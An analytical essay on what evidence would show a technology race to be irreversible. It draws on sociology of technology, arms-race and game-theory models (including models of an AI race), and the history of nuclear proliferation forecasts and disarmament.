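# What Evidence Would Show That a Technology Race Has Become Irreversible

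## What "irreversible" means for a technology race

In a technology race, two or more actors, usually states or companies, develop a technology faster than they otherwise would because each expects the others to get it. Observers and participants often say that a race has passed a point of no return, after which nobody can stop it any longer. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, US President John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that the world might have 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless talks on a test ban succeeded. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay on the future of AI, Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape.

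Kennedy feared a point of no return that was still ahead, and he gave a condition, a number and a date. Altman's sentence includes none of these and places the point in the past. To know what evidence would count for or against either statement, we must specify what would be impossible to undo.

### Knowledge, capability, use and the race itself

Calling a technology race "irreversible" can mean that nobody can unlearn the knowledge, dismantle the capability, prevent its use, or end the race, in which each side speeds up because of the other. People shift between these meanings, often moving from the easily accepted claim about knowledge to the more debatable claim about the race.

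Knowledge is the hardest of the four to reverse. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938 and published the result within weeks. No treaty could have erased that knowledge afterward, but most states have never built a nuclear bomb.

An actor can give up a capability and still know how to rebuild it. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, but the chemistry of nerve agents is still in the literature. A state with a chemical industry could make them again, so destroying the weapons only delays rearmament. The useful measure here is reconstitution time, which is how long an actor that gave up a capability would need to get it back. If that would take years, others can notice and respond, but if it would take only weeks, dismantling the capability changes little.

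States can also keep a capability without using it. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield.

Finally, a race can end while the capabilities behind it remain. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to the Moon in the 1960s. After the American landing in 1969, the Soviet Union gave up its own crewed lunar programme, and in 1975 an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit. Both countries still had the rockets and engineers, and both continued to send people into space. But the race ended because one side had won, so it offers little reassurance about races that have no finish line.

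### For whom, at what cost, within what time

Irreversibility in a technology race is better treated as a matter of degree. A race is irreversible to the extent that no actor, and no group of actors that could feasibly work together, could stop or undo it with losses and within a time they would accept. The answer therefore depends on which actors, losses and timescale are considered. A single company that drops out may only lose its place, while all the leading companies together, or the governments that regulate them, could stop the race. A government might be able to end a race but be unwilling to cause the deep recession that would result. A ten-year phase-out would be too slow to prevent a danger expected in two years.

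Michel Callon, a French sociologist, also treated irreversibility as a matter of degree, in the chapter "Techno-economic networks and irreversibility" in Law (1991), *A Sociology of Monsters*. He analysed "translations", the acts by which one actor defines the role of others, whether people or machines. A carmaker, for instance, casts drivers as buyers of petrol. How irreversible a translation is depends on how far it has become impossible to return to a point where it was "only one amongst others", and on how far it determines the translations that follow. These need separate evidence, because an arrangement might be very durable without shaping anything that comes after it. For a race, the evidence would have to show whether the actors can still do anything other than race, and whether the race is already determining future factories, careers and technical standards.

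Callon proposes that a network becomes harder to reverse as the links among its people, machines and contracts grow more numerous and varied, because changing any one link means renegotiating more of the others. Standards make change harder still by excluding newcomers that are incompatible with them. At that stage, the obstacle to going back has become an expense, which one can begin to estimate.

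Callon remarks that irreversibility can be measured only "when it is put to the test", and that every translation, however secure it looks, is in principle reversible. Markets sometimes collapse, and scientific specialties sometimes break apart. A race that nobody has seriously tried to stop therefore provides very little evidence about whether anyone could stop it. We would see years of undisturbed racing if the race were locked in, but also if nobody had tried to stop it.

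David Collingridge had approached the same problem from the decision-maker's side in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he described a "dilemma of control" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). While a technology is young and easy to steer, people do not know enough about its harms to justify steering it. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the motor car. In 1908 it was still easy to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later the harms were plain, but the car had undergone what Collingridge called entrenchment, meaning that so many other technologies depended on it that changing it meant changing them too.

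Entrenchment is also a matter of degree. The last country to stop using leaded petrol in cars did so in 2021, about half a century after the United States began phasing it out. Whether its use counts as reversible depends on how long a delay is acceptable.

Collingridge still saw hope for control. He argued that if prediction fails, people should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By his criteria, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it quickly and cheaply. He called the cost of the fix the "control cost". Genus and Stirling list the features he associated with technologies that are hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks and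 the US space shuttle. He thought competition among firms or states makes the problem worse, because rivals who all picture the same future compete to perfect one approach and stop looking at others. A race can therefore narrow the options before anyone has built very much.

Croy finds a gap in this advice. Ease of correction costs money, and nobody can say early on how much of it to buy. If the effect of cars on the air was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the cost of monitoring it. Croy adds that where time presses, as in the space race or a rush to market, the less flexible course can be just as reasonable. I take that to be the serious difficulty for races

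In a race, each side thinks it would give up too much by staying flexible. But Croy also argues that the dilemma is less severe for most technologies, which fall somewhere between total ignorance and total rigidity. Forecasting the effects of the electric car in 1990, for example, was far easier than forecasting those of the car in 1908. There can therefore be a period when people know enough and control is still practical, and any point of no return would come at the end of it.

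### Irreversible, inevitable, or only fast

A development is irreversible if it could once have gone differently but no longer can, and inevitable if no choice at any time would have prevented it. To show that a technology race was inevitable, researchers would have to examine what alternatives existed and whether anyone could have taken them. They would need evidence of what the actors could still do now to show that the race has become irreversible.

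*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) makes a related distinction between "strong" believers in transformative AI, who hold that the transformation is bound to come, and "weak" believers, who hold that it is likely. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge is a strong believer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one, since he made the transformation depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. A weak claim like Bostrom's allows that someone could interrupt the trend.

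*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that electricity, cars and computers transformed the world without anyone "winning" them in a way that upset the balance of power. Inventors got rich, other countries caught up, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a state either had them or did not, whereas a rival without the newest stealth bomber just had a slightly worse plane. On this view, AI is a race worth winning only if there is some threshold past which it improves itself explosively. This is a good argument about whether the prize justifies the hurry, but it does not settle whether a race exists, since actors can speed up in response to each other even if the prize turns out to be ordinary.

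Claims of inevitability often rely on technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own path and society adapts to it. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate to Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill "society with the industrial capitalist". The main objection is that people choose which designs to fund, which to forbid and how to use them, and that the path they took looks like the only one because nobody built the others. criticalmaas, in *No True Scotland*, gathers cases of premodern societies whose technology diverged in surprising ways, and infers that there are more viable paths than one would naively assume, though how far this applies to the modern world is open to dispute. Dotson (2015) notes that the doctrine has an antidemocratic slant, because citizens have nothing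 to decide about a machine they believe to be unavoidable. A more careful version of determinism holds that competition drives adoption, because over decades states and firms that turn down a useful weapon or machine lose ground to those that take it up. That version is harder to dismiss, but it makes the outcome depend on rivalry, and rivals have sometimes reached agreements.

### When the belief changes the race

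Rivalry can escalate even when nobody wants it. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to be safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Each state may intend only to defend itself, but it sees the others' responses as a reason to do more.

Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes something close to this. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each counters the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war. Merton's main illustration is a fictitious bank in 1932, which is sound until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and make the rumour true by rushing to withdraw their money. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in his definition, begins as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts behaviour that makes it come true. The prophet can then point to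 events as proof of having been right all along. Merton also mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy" (now usually called self-defeating), which fails because people act on it. A warning that prompts a treaty would be an example.

Collingridge noticed a version of this in energy planning and called it the "hedging circle". As Genus and Stirling explain it, planners assume high growth in demand as a precaution and build the power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as the planners assumed.

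Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes a self-fulfilling prophecy from a correct prediction by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the actors had believed something else. A prediction that a bank will fail is self-fulfilling if the bank would have survived had its depositors trusted it, but not if the bank was already insolvent. For a race, the question is whether the competitors would have slowed down had they believed that slowing down together was possible. If so, the claim that nobody could stop the race helped keep it going. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in transformative AI creates pressure to develop it first.

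Biggs adds a second requirement for a self-fulfilling prophecy, that at least some of the actors mistake the cause. British drivers keep to the left because they expect others to, but they know this is why, so the practice is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. The same distinction applies to races. A chief executive who says "we race because they race" may understand the situation exactly and still be unable to stop without an agreement and a way to verify it. An executive who thinks the race runs on its own momentum may never look for either.

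### What the claim has to rule out

A claim about the world is testable only if some observation would count against it. "Nobody can stop this race" is untestable if its defenders can dismiss every slowdown or treaty as a temporary delay. Two predictions discussed by Fisher and Severini show the difference. In 1983 Vinge held that the Singularity, a point at which machine intelligence carries progress beyond human understanding, was more certain than the process that would lead to it. Vinge wrote that this process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important", so the failure of any particular route would not have counted against the claim. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the rate at which coal output doubled and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That prediction could be checked, and it was wrong,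 because progress in 2025 was fast but its rate was finite.

Testing a claim that a race is irreversible requires knowing who supposedly could not stop it, what would count as stopping it, and what limits on time and losses apply. For example, someone might claim that the American and Chinese governments, acting together, could not halve the growth in computing power for the largest AI training runs within two years without losses that both would refuse to bear. The claim would be false if they did it. A failed attempt would support the claim in proportion to how hard they had tried, so an inspected agreement that broke down under pressure would be much stronger evidence than a summit that produced only a communiqué.

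## Formal models of races that run away or lock in

A formal model reduces a race to a few equations or payoffs, so that anyone can calculate what follows from each assumption. It can show which conditions would have to hold for a race to be irreversible, and therefore what to measure, but it cannot show that a real race meets them. Speed is a poor guide to irreversibility because, in the oldest of these models, a race can accelerate without limit and still end once the rivals react less to each other.

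### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows two countries whose armaments at time t are x and y:

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which that country's armaments grow. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's weapons. The coefficients m and n measure fatigue, which is how much the expense of a country's existing weapons slows its buildup. The constants g and h represent grievances, which push a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons. They are negative for a content country.

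Both countries' arms levels stop changing at x = (ng + ah)/(mn − ab) and y = (mh + bg)/(mn − ab). According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, the race settles there if mn exceeds ab, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction, and runs away if ab exceeds mn.

Suppose m = n = 0.3 and g = h = 1. When a = b = 0.2, mn (0.09) is greater than ab (0.04), and each country's arms settle at 10 units. When a = b = 0.4, ab rises to 0.16 and arms grow without limit. Starting from nothing, each country has about 17 units after ten years and 64 after twenty. If both countries then calm down and a and b return to 0.2, their arms start to shrink at once, fall to about 17 units in another twenty years, and eventually settle at 10, the same level as without the runaway.

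One country can end this runaway alone. If only b falls to 0.2, ab is 0.08, just under 0.09, and the race settles at 70 for the country that is still nervous and 50 for the calmer one. Towards the end, the remaining distance to those levels halves only about every 40 years, so the race is reversible, but perhaps not within an acceptable time.

With positive grievances, the model allows explosive races but has no point of no return. Negative grievances can create a threshold. With a = b = 0.4 and g = h = −1, both sides' arms dwindle if both start below 10 and grow without limit if both start above it.

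Richardson thought Europe had crossed such a threshold before 1914. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other, assumed that both sides reacted and tired at the same rates, and plotted the yearly rise in their combined defence budgets against the size of those budgets. The points lay close to a straight line, on which each extra £1 million of spending went with a further rise of £0.73 million a year. The line reached zero growth at about £195 million, and the four countries spent £199 million in 1909, so on this reading, spending about 2 per cent less would have put them on a peaceful path. The threshold exists only while a and b stay high, and if they fall far enough, arms come down from any level.

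That fit rests on four data points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that exponential growth does not prove that rivals are reacting to each other. Each country's arms industry might be driving its own budget, or both countries might be responding to a third. Most surveys of the statistical work find little evidence of stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan appeared to fit one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both openly became nuclear powers.

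To apply the model to an ongoing race, researchers would have to know what each side is reacting to and estimate a and b, the part of each side's effort that it would drop if its rival did the same. Richardson tried a version in which countries respond to the gap between their arms, y − x, instead of the rival's total. In that version, the race always settles. He thought it inadequate because arms races do occur, but a company that only wants to catch up may behave more like this than like a frightened state.

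### Two stable outcomes

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Game theory assumes that they do think, and its models can have two stable outcomes with a tipping point between them, which his basic case lacks. A point of no return requires both, because if there is only one stable outcome, the rivals drift back to it from any starting point.

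The simplest example is the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag if all of them cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Two rivals each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers show what one of them gets:

| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

When both sides hold back, each gets 4, and one that switched to racing would get 3. When both race, each gets 2, and one that stopped alone would get 0. Neither side can do better by changing course alone, so both outcomes are what game theorists call Nash equilibria.

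Which outcome the rivals reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let p be the chance that the other side restrains. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. If each side puts the chance at 80 per cent, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both hold back. If a widely believed claim that the race is inevitable lowers that figure to 50 per cent, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5. Both then race, and each sees the other doing what the claim predicted. This is an example of Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because the change in belief alone caused the race.

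If racing alone yields 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is now worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever p is. Both sides race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would get by holding back. Reassurance doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will hold back still gets more by racing (5 instead of 4). An agreement would have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would bring the 5 back to 3 and restore the stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of all cheats, the penalty would have to be 4.

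Both of these games can end with everybody racing, so evidence that two rivals are racing cannot show which game they are playing. To find out, one would have to know what each side would do if it were sure the other had stopped.

### Lock-in

In both games, two racing rivals could still both gain by stopping together. For the race to be irreversible even when they act together, racing must have reduced the value of stopping. If years of investment cut the payoff from mutual restraint from 4 to 1, the rivals would no longer want an agreement that would once have benefited them both.

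The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how early choices can close off later ones. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a 1983 working paper that he developed into a well-known 1989 article, people choose one after another between two technologies, each of which becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. Suppose half of them prefer technology A by 10 units and half prefer B by 10, and each earlier adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's value. While neither leads by more than 10 adoptions, everyone takes their own favourite, and the lead shifts with the order in which people happen to arrive. Once A is 11 ahead, even those who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. One technology or the other eventually gets that far ahead, on average after about 120 adoptions.

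This model has an exact point of no return. Subsidising a few customers could change the outcome before that point, but afterwards a government would need a subsidy large enough to offset the leader's advantage, which grows with every sale. The worse technology may win. Arthur added in 1989 that expectations can strengthen the effect, since people who foresee which technology will win have a reason to adopt it early.

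Railways are a standard example. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it. But railways also show that a group can reverse a choice that no member could reverse alone. Over about two days in 1886, railway companies across the American South moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track to make their lines compatible with the rest of the country's.

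The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied to Arthur in 1995 that harmful lock-in is rarely shown. An old choice may persist without doing harm, or people may regret it now even though nobody could have known better at the time. They count lock-in as a real failure only if people could have known of a better option and had a feasible way to take it. They reason that if a switch would gain more than it costs, somebody can usually make money by arranging it. They had already examined the favourite example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found only weak evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better.

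That reasoning is weaker for a race between states, since no investor can buy both sides and profit from ending the race. A race that costs too much to leave is irreversible whether or not an economist would call staying in it a mistake. But Liebowitz and Margolis set a useful standard of proof. Anyone who says that a race has locked in should be able to name the alternative, estimate the cost of switching to it, and show that the race has increased that cost. Large sums already spent don't prove lock-in, since money that nobody can recover is no reason to spend more.

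### Hysteresis and warning signs

Fertiliser running off farmland can suddenly turn a clear shallow lake murky. The run-off then has to fall far below its level just before the change for the water to clear, because the plants that kept it clear have died. This is called hysteresis, which means that the state of a system depends on how it got there, so returning the cause to its earlier level does not reverse the effect.

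The stag hunt behaves the same way. If both sides begin by restraining and the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because of a technical breakthrough, both start racing. If that payoff then falls back to 3, they go on racing, because whoever stops alone still gets 0 instead of 2. Restoring the old conditions therefore does not end the race. That takes something else, such as an agreement or a guarantee that raises the lone restrainer's payoff above 2. A race that continued after its original cause had gone would thus be good evidence of hysteresis, much better than a race that continued while the cause remained.

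In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the statistical signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. The main sign is slower recovery from small disturbances. Suppose that each month's deviation from normal is a fraction r of the last month's, plus a random shock. If r is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after a month, but if r is 0.9, losing half takes more than six months. As r rises, successive measurements resemble each other more, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The measurements also vary more, because the effects of old shocks last longer and add to those of new ones. The variance is proportional to 1/(1 − r²), so it grows about fourfold as r goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

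A single technology race gives too little data for this method. The method needs many regular readings around a fairly steady state, but spending in a race climbs every year, so the result depends on how the analyst removes the trend. With ten annual readings, an estimated autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so an apparent rise to 0.8 could easily be chance, and Richardson had only five annual budgets. Ecologists can compare many lakes, and experimenters can run many groups of volunteers through the same game, but nobody can rerun the race for the atomic bomb. A discovery or an invasion can also push a system past a tipping point with no slow approach to detect. Even a clear signal would show only that a tipping point was near, whereas the claim at issue is usually that the race has already passed it.

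### Models of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care which team wins to 1 if it considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster.

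With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 67 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, or if all capabilities are public. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero if no capabilities are known, but only to 42 per cent if all are public. Knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous because a leader with a rival close behind will skimp on safety.

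To use the model, one would have to observe the number of teams, the size of the lead, the enmity between them, and how much skill matters relative to recklessness. The model is of little use for judging whether a race is irreversible, however, because the teams cannot stay out of the race and choose only how carefully to run it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give states that option. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman start from the same assumptions and argue that racing would be disastrous. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system able to defeat any army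 would be a mortal danger if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore rather hold back if the other did, which makes the race a stag hunt, or in their words a "trust dilemma".

Their illustration gives each side a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff.) Restraint then has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the other side restrains itself is above 1/9. They conclude that verification, meaning each side's checks on the other, could be "far from perfect" and still work, because mutual restraint is worth so much more than mutual racing.

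The critical chance depends on what a state loses by restraining while the other races and what it loses by racing while the other restrains. It equals the first loss divided by the sum of the two, so the distance between the equilibria alone does not determine it. If the payoff from racing alone were 9.9 instead of 2, the equilibria would be just as far apart, but the critical chance would be about 91 per cent.

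Katzke and Futerman's example of a realist state supports the same conclusion. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally terrible, so it builds. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of a coup, which are a large part of their case, but it shows how much the decision depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. One can more directly observe whether a secret project would be visible. Katzke and Futerman think it would be, because it would need enormous data centres, though they concede that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

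In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use one inequality to determine which of the two games a race is. Two countries pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that gets it first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating when the other country does not therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

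With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 16. Their payoffs also imply that restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival restrains is at least the gain divided by c, which is 80 per cent if c is 20 and 40 per cent if c is 40. The size of A − B is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, which would shrink the gain from racing.

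Abraham and colleagues also let the race run over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI industries. Suppose the gain from accelerating exceeds c by 10, but steady development earns 2 more per round than accelerating does. If each country commits to one policy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable only while the chance of arrival in any given round is below one in six. Restraint that held while AGI seemed distant can therefore collapse as AGI comes closer, even though no payoff has changed. A forecast that AGI is near could have the same effect if leaders believed it, even if it was wrong. The relevant evidence would therefore be when decision-makers expect AGI to arrive.

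Danger can also encourage restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a similar game with risks that accumulate, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be for states to pause. It assumes that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and measures the harm relative to the value of winning safely, which is set at 1. Its formulas give two thresholds for two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty. If the harm is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between these thresholds, it is stable for both to race or for both to pause, and which happens depends on whether they trust each other.

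A smaller prize for the winner lowers both thresholds, as does greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A weakness of the model is that a state that "pauses" can still win, so the model describes very careful development more than a ban.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler rule. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of disaster is enough to turn the race into a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. A commenter objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may value winning far more highly. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The disagreement is about what leaders want, which can only partly be inferred from their speeches.

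In all the games where trust matters, trust depends on the ability to detect cheating, and AI may also change that. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a contest between technologies that help a state build a nuclear bomb secretly and technologies that help others detect it. They put today's capabilities at 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, as it has tended to do after crises. States attempt a secret bomb at a base rate of once every 20 years, and up to four times as often when concealment is far ahead. The table shows how many undetected attempts they expect over ten years.

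| Concealment at first doubles every | Usual upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.44 | 0.90 |

When concealment grows at the slowest pace, a determined effort keeps detection ahead for the whole decade. At the fastest pace, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months with the usual detection upgrades and 17 months with the large ones, and detection never catches up. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would do better in that case to restrict the enabling technologies or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. When concealment is growing fast, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size does.

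The model's exact figures deserve little trust, because its capability scores have no natural unit and Allison and Herzog offer it as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. They assume that the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent, and raising this minimum to 15 per cent halves the expected number of attempts in the fastest scenarios. Observers would have to measure how quickly each capability is improving, for instance by having one team hide a mock facility and another look for it every year. If the hiders kept gaining, a state's confidence in its rival's restraint could fall below the critical level, and an agreement could fail before anyone had broken it.

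## Nuclear weapons: the predicted spread, the actual spread and the reversals

Nuclear weapons have the longest record of claims that a technology race was out of control, and enough time has passed to check most of them. Some are about the spread of the bomb to new states, and others are about the arsenals of states that already have it. The bomb spread much more slowly than most forecasters expected. The arsenals grew to about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s, have since shrunk by more than four fifths, and may be about to grow again.

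### Sixty years of forecasts

When Kennedy spoke in March 1963, four states had tested nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At the same news conference, he went beyond his figures for 1970 and 1975 and imagined a president facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". That range included the existing nuclear states, but *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) and *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) both present it as a prediction of 15 to 25 new ones, which makes the error look larger than it was. The error was still large, since only nine states have nuclear weapons today: the original four, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

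Kennedy's forecast depended on the outcome of the test-ban talks. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear testing except underground. Kennedy had wanted a broader ban, but the talks had not failed, so later events could not clearly confirm or refute his forecast.

A month before Kennedy's public forecast, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memorandum naming eight states that might build the bomb within a decade and rating how much each government wanted it. McNamara put China first and Israel second, and they were the only two of the eight that built a bomb within the ten years. The ranking by motive was therefore much more accurate than the list, but Kennedy gave the public a number without the ranking.

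Yusuf surveyed six decades of such forecasts. The table compares four of them with what happened. The National Planning Association was an American research group, and Leonard Beaton was a British defence writer.

| Forecast | States named | Those that ever built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960: able to make a few bombs within five years | 12 | France, China, India |
| McNamara, 1963: might have the bomb within ten years | 8 | China, Israel, India, South Africa |
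| Beaton, 1966: might have it between 1975 and 1985 | 8 | Pakistan, South Africa |
| CIA, 1975: had the potential and the incentives | 10 | Pakistan, South Africa |

The first and last rows are about what states could do, so scoring them as predictions is a little harsh. But forecasters at the time often treated ability and intention as the same thing. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that every country able to make atomic weapons had done so, although Canada had not. Yusuf considers this emphasis on technology over intent the main mistake analysts made before 1964. Even Beaton had been an optimist in 1962, when he and John Maddox argued that the right incentives could persuade states to hold back. After China's first test in 1964, he wrote that there might be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

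The pessimism also limited what people thought governments could do. In 1975, a year after India's first test, CIA analysts no longer questioned whether more countries would get nuclear weapons. They thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

Forecasters also sometimes underestimated the spread. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Its 1975 list of ten candidates did not include North Korea. Yusuf points out that every state that eventually built the bomb had appeared on a list of suspects, but this is weak evidence of foresight when lists were as long as Beaton's.

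The warnings returned after the Cold War. *The Nuclear Tipping Point*, a 2004 book edited by Kurt Campbell, Robert Einhorn and Mitchell Reiss, examined eight states that had renounced the bomb but might reconsider: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Syria, Turkey and Germany. In it, Reiss (2004) wrote that the world might soon reach a point where many countries would decide to acquire nuclear arsenals at short notice. This could be set off by a single new nuclear state or by a vague sense that "proliferation was inevitable and self-restraint futile".

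Twenty-two years later, none of the eight countries has a nuclear weapon. Syria probably came closest, with a secret reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, which was one of the triggers Reiss described, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not follow. Reiss hedged nearly every claim with "may" or "could", so this does not strictly refute the warning, but it does count against the idea that one new nuclear state is enough to make its neighbours build their own weapons.

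### How many states tried, and how many stopped

The number of states that have tried to get nuclear weapons depends on what counts as trying. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, starts from the highest count he could find, 39 states, or about a fifth of UN members. That count includes every state that ever engaged in relevant nuclear activities, even if its government never decided to pursue a weapon. Pelopidas counts 28 states that abandoned their nuclear ambitions and ten that achieved them, which are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa.

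*The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) uses a similarly broad term, "nuclear weapon activities". In a 2017 dataset, the political scientist Philipp Bleek separates the stages and counts 31 states that at least explored the option, 17 that launched a weapons programme and ten that acquired weapons.

Thus 26 per cent of the states in the broadest count succeeded, as did 32 per cent of those that explored the option and 59 per cent of those that launched a programme. The claim that most states that try for the bomb give up is true only if commissioning a study counts as trying. The 59 per cent figure matters most for a claim about irreversibility, because those states had already committed money and people. Even so, seven of the 17 states that launched a programme stopped short of a weapon or had not reached one.

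Researchers also disagree about which states count as having had nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, thousands of its warheads were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Pelopidas counts these three as nuclear states and finds that the world total fell from ten to six between 1991 and 1996, as South Africa dismantled its weapons and the other three returned theirs to Russia. Bleek leaves the three out because they never built or fully controlled the weapons. Pelopidas's totals also omit India and Pakistan, although Reiss reports that US intelligence had concluded by May 1990 that Pakistan had assembled bombs. Adding both countries would raise the totals to 12 and eight, which is still a fall of four.

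HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, believes Ukraine could have turned its inherited warheads into a working arsenal. But keeping the warheads would have made it an international pariah just when it was seeking recognition as an independent democracy. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in exchange for security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States.

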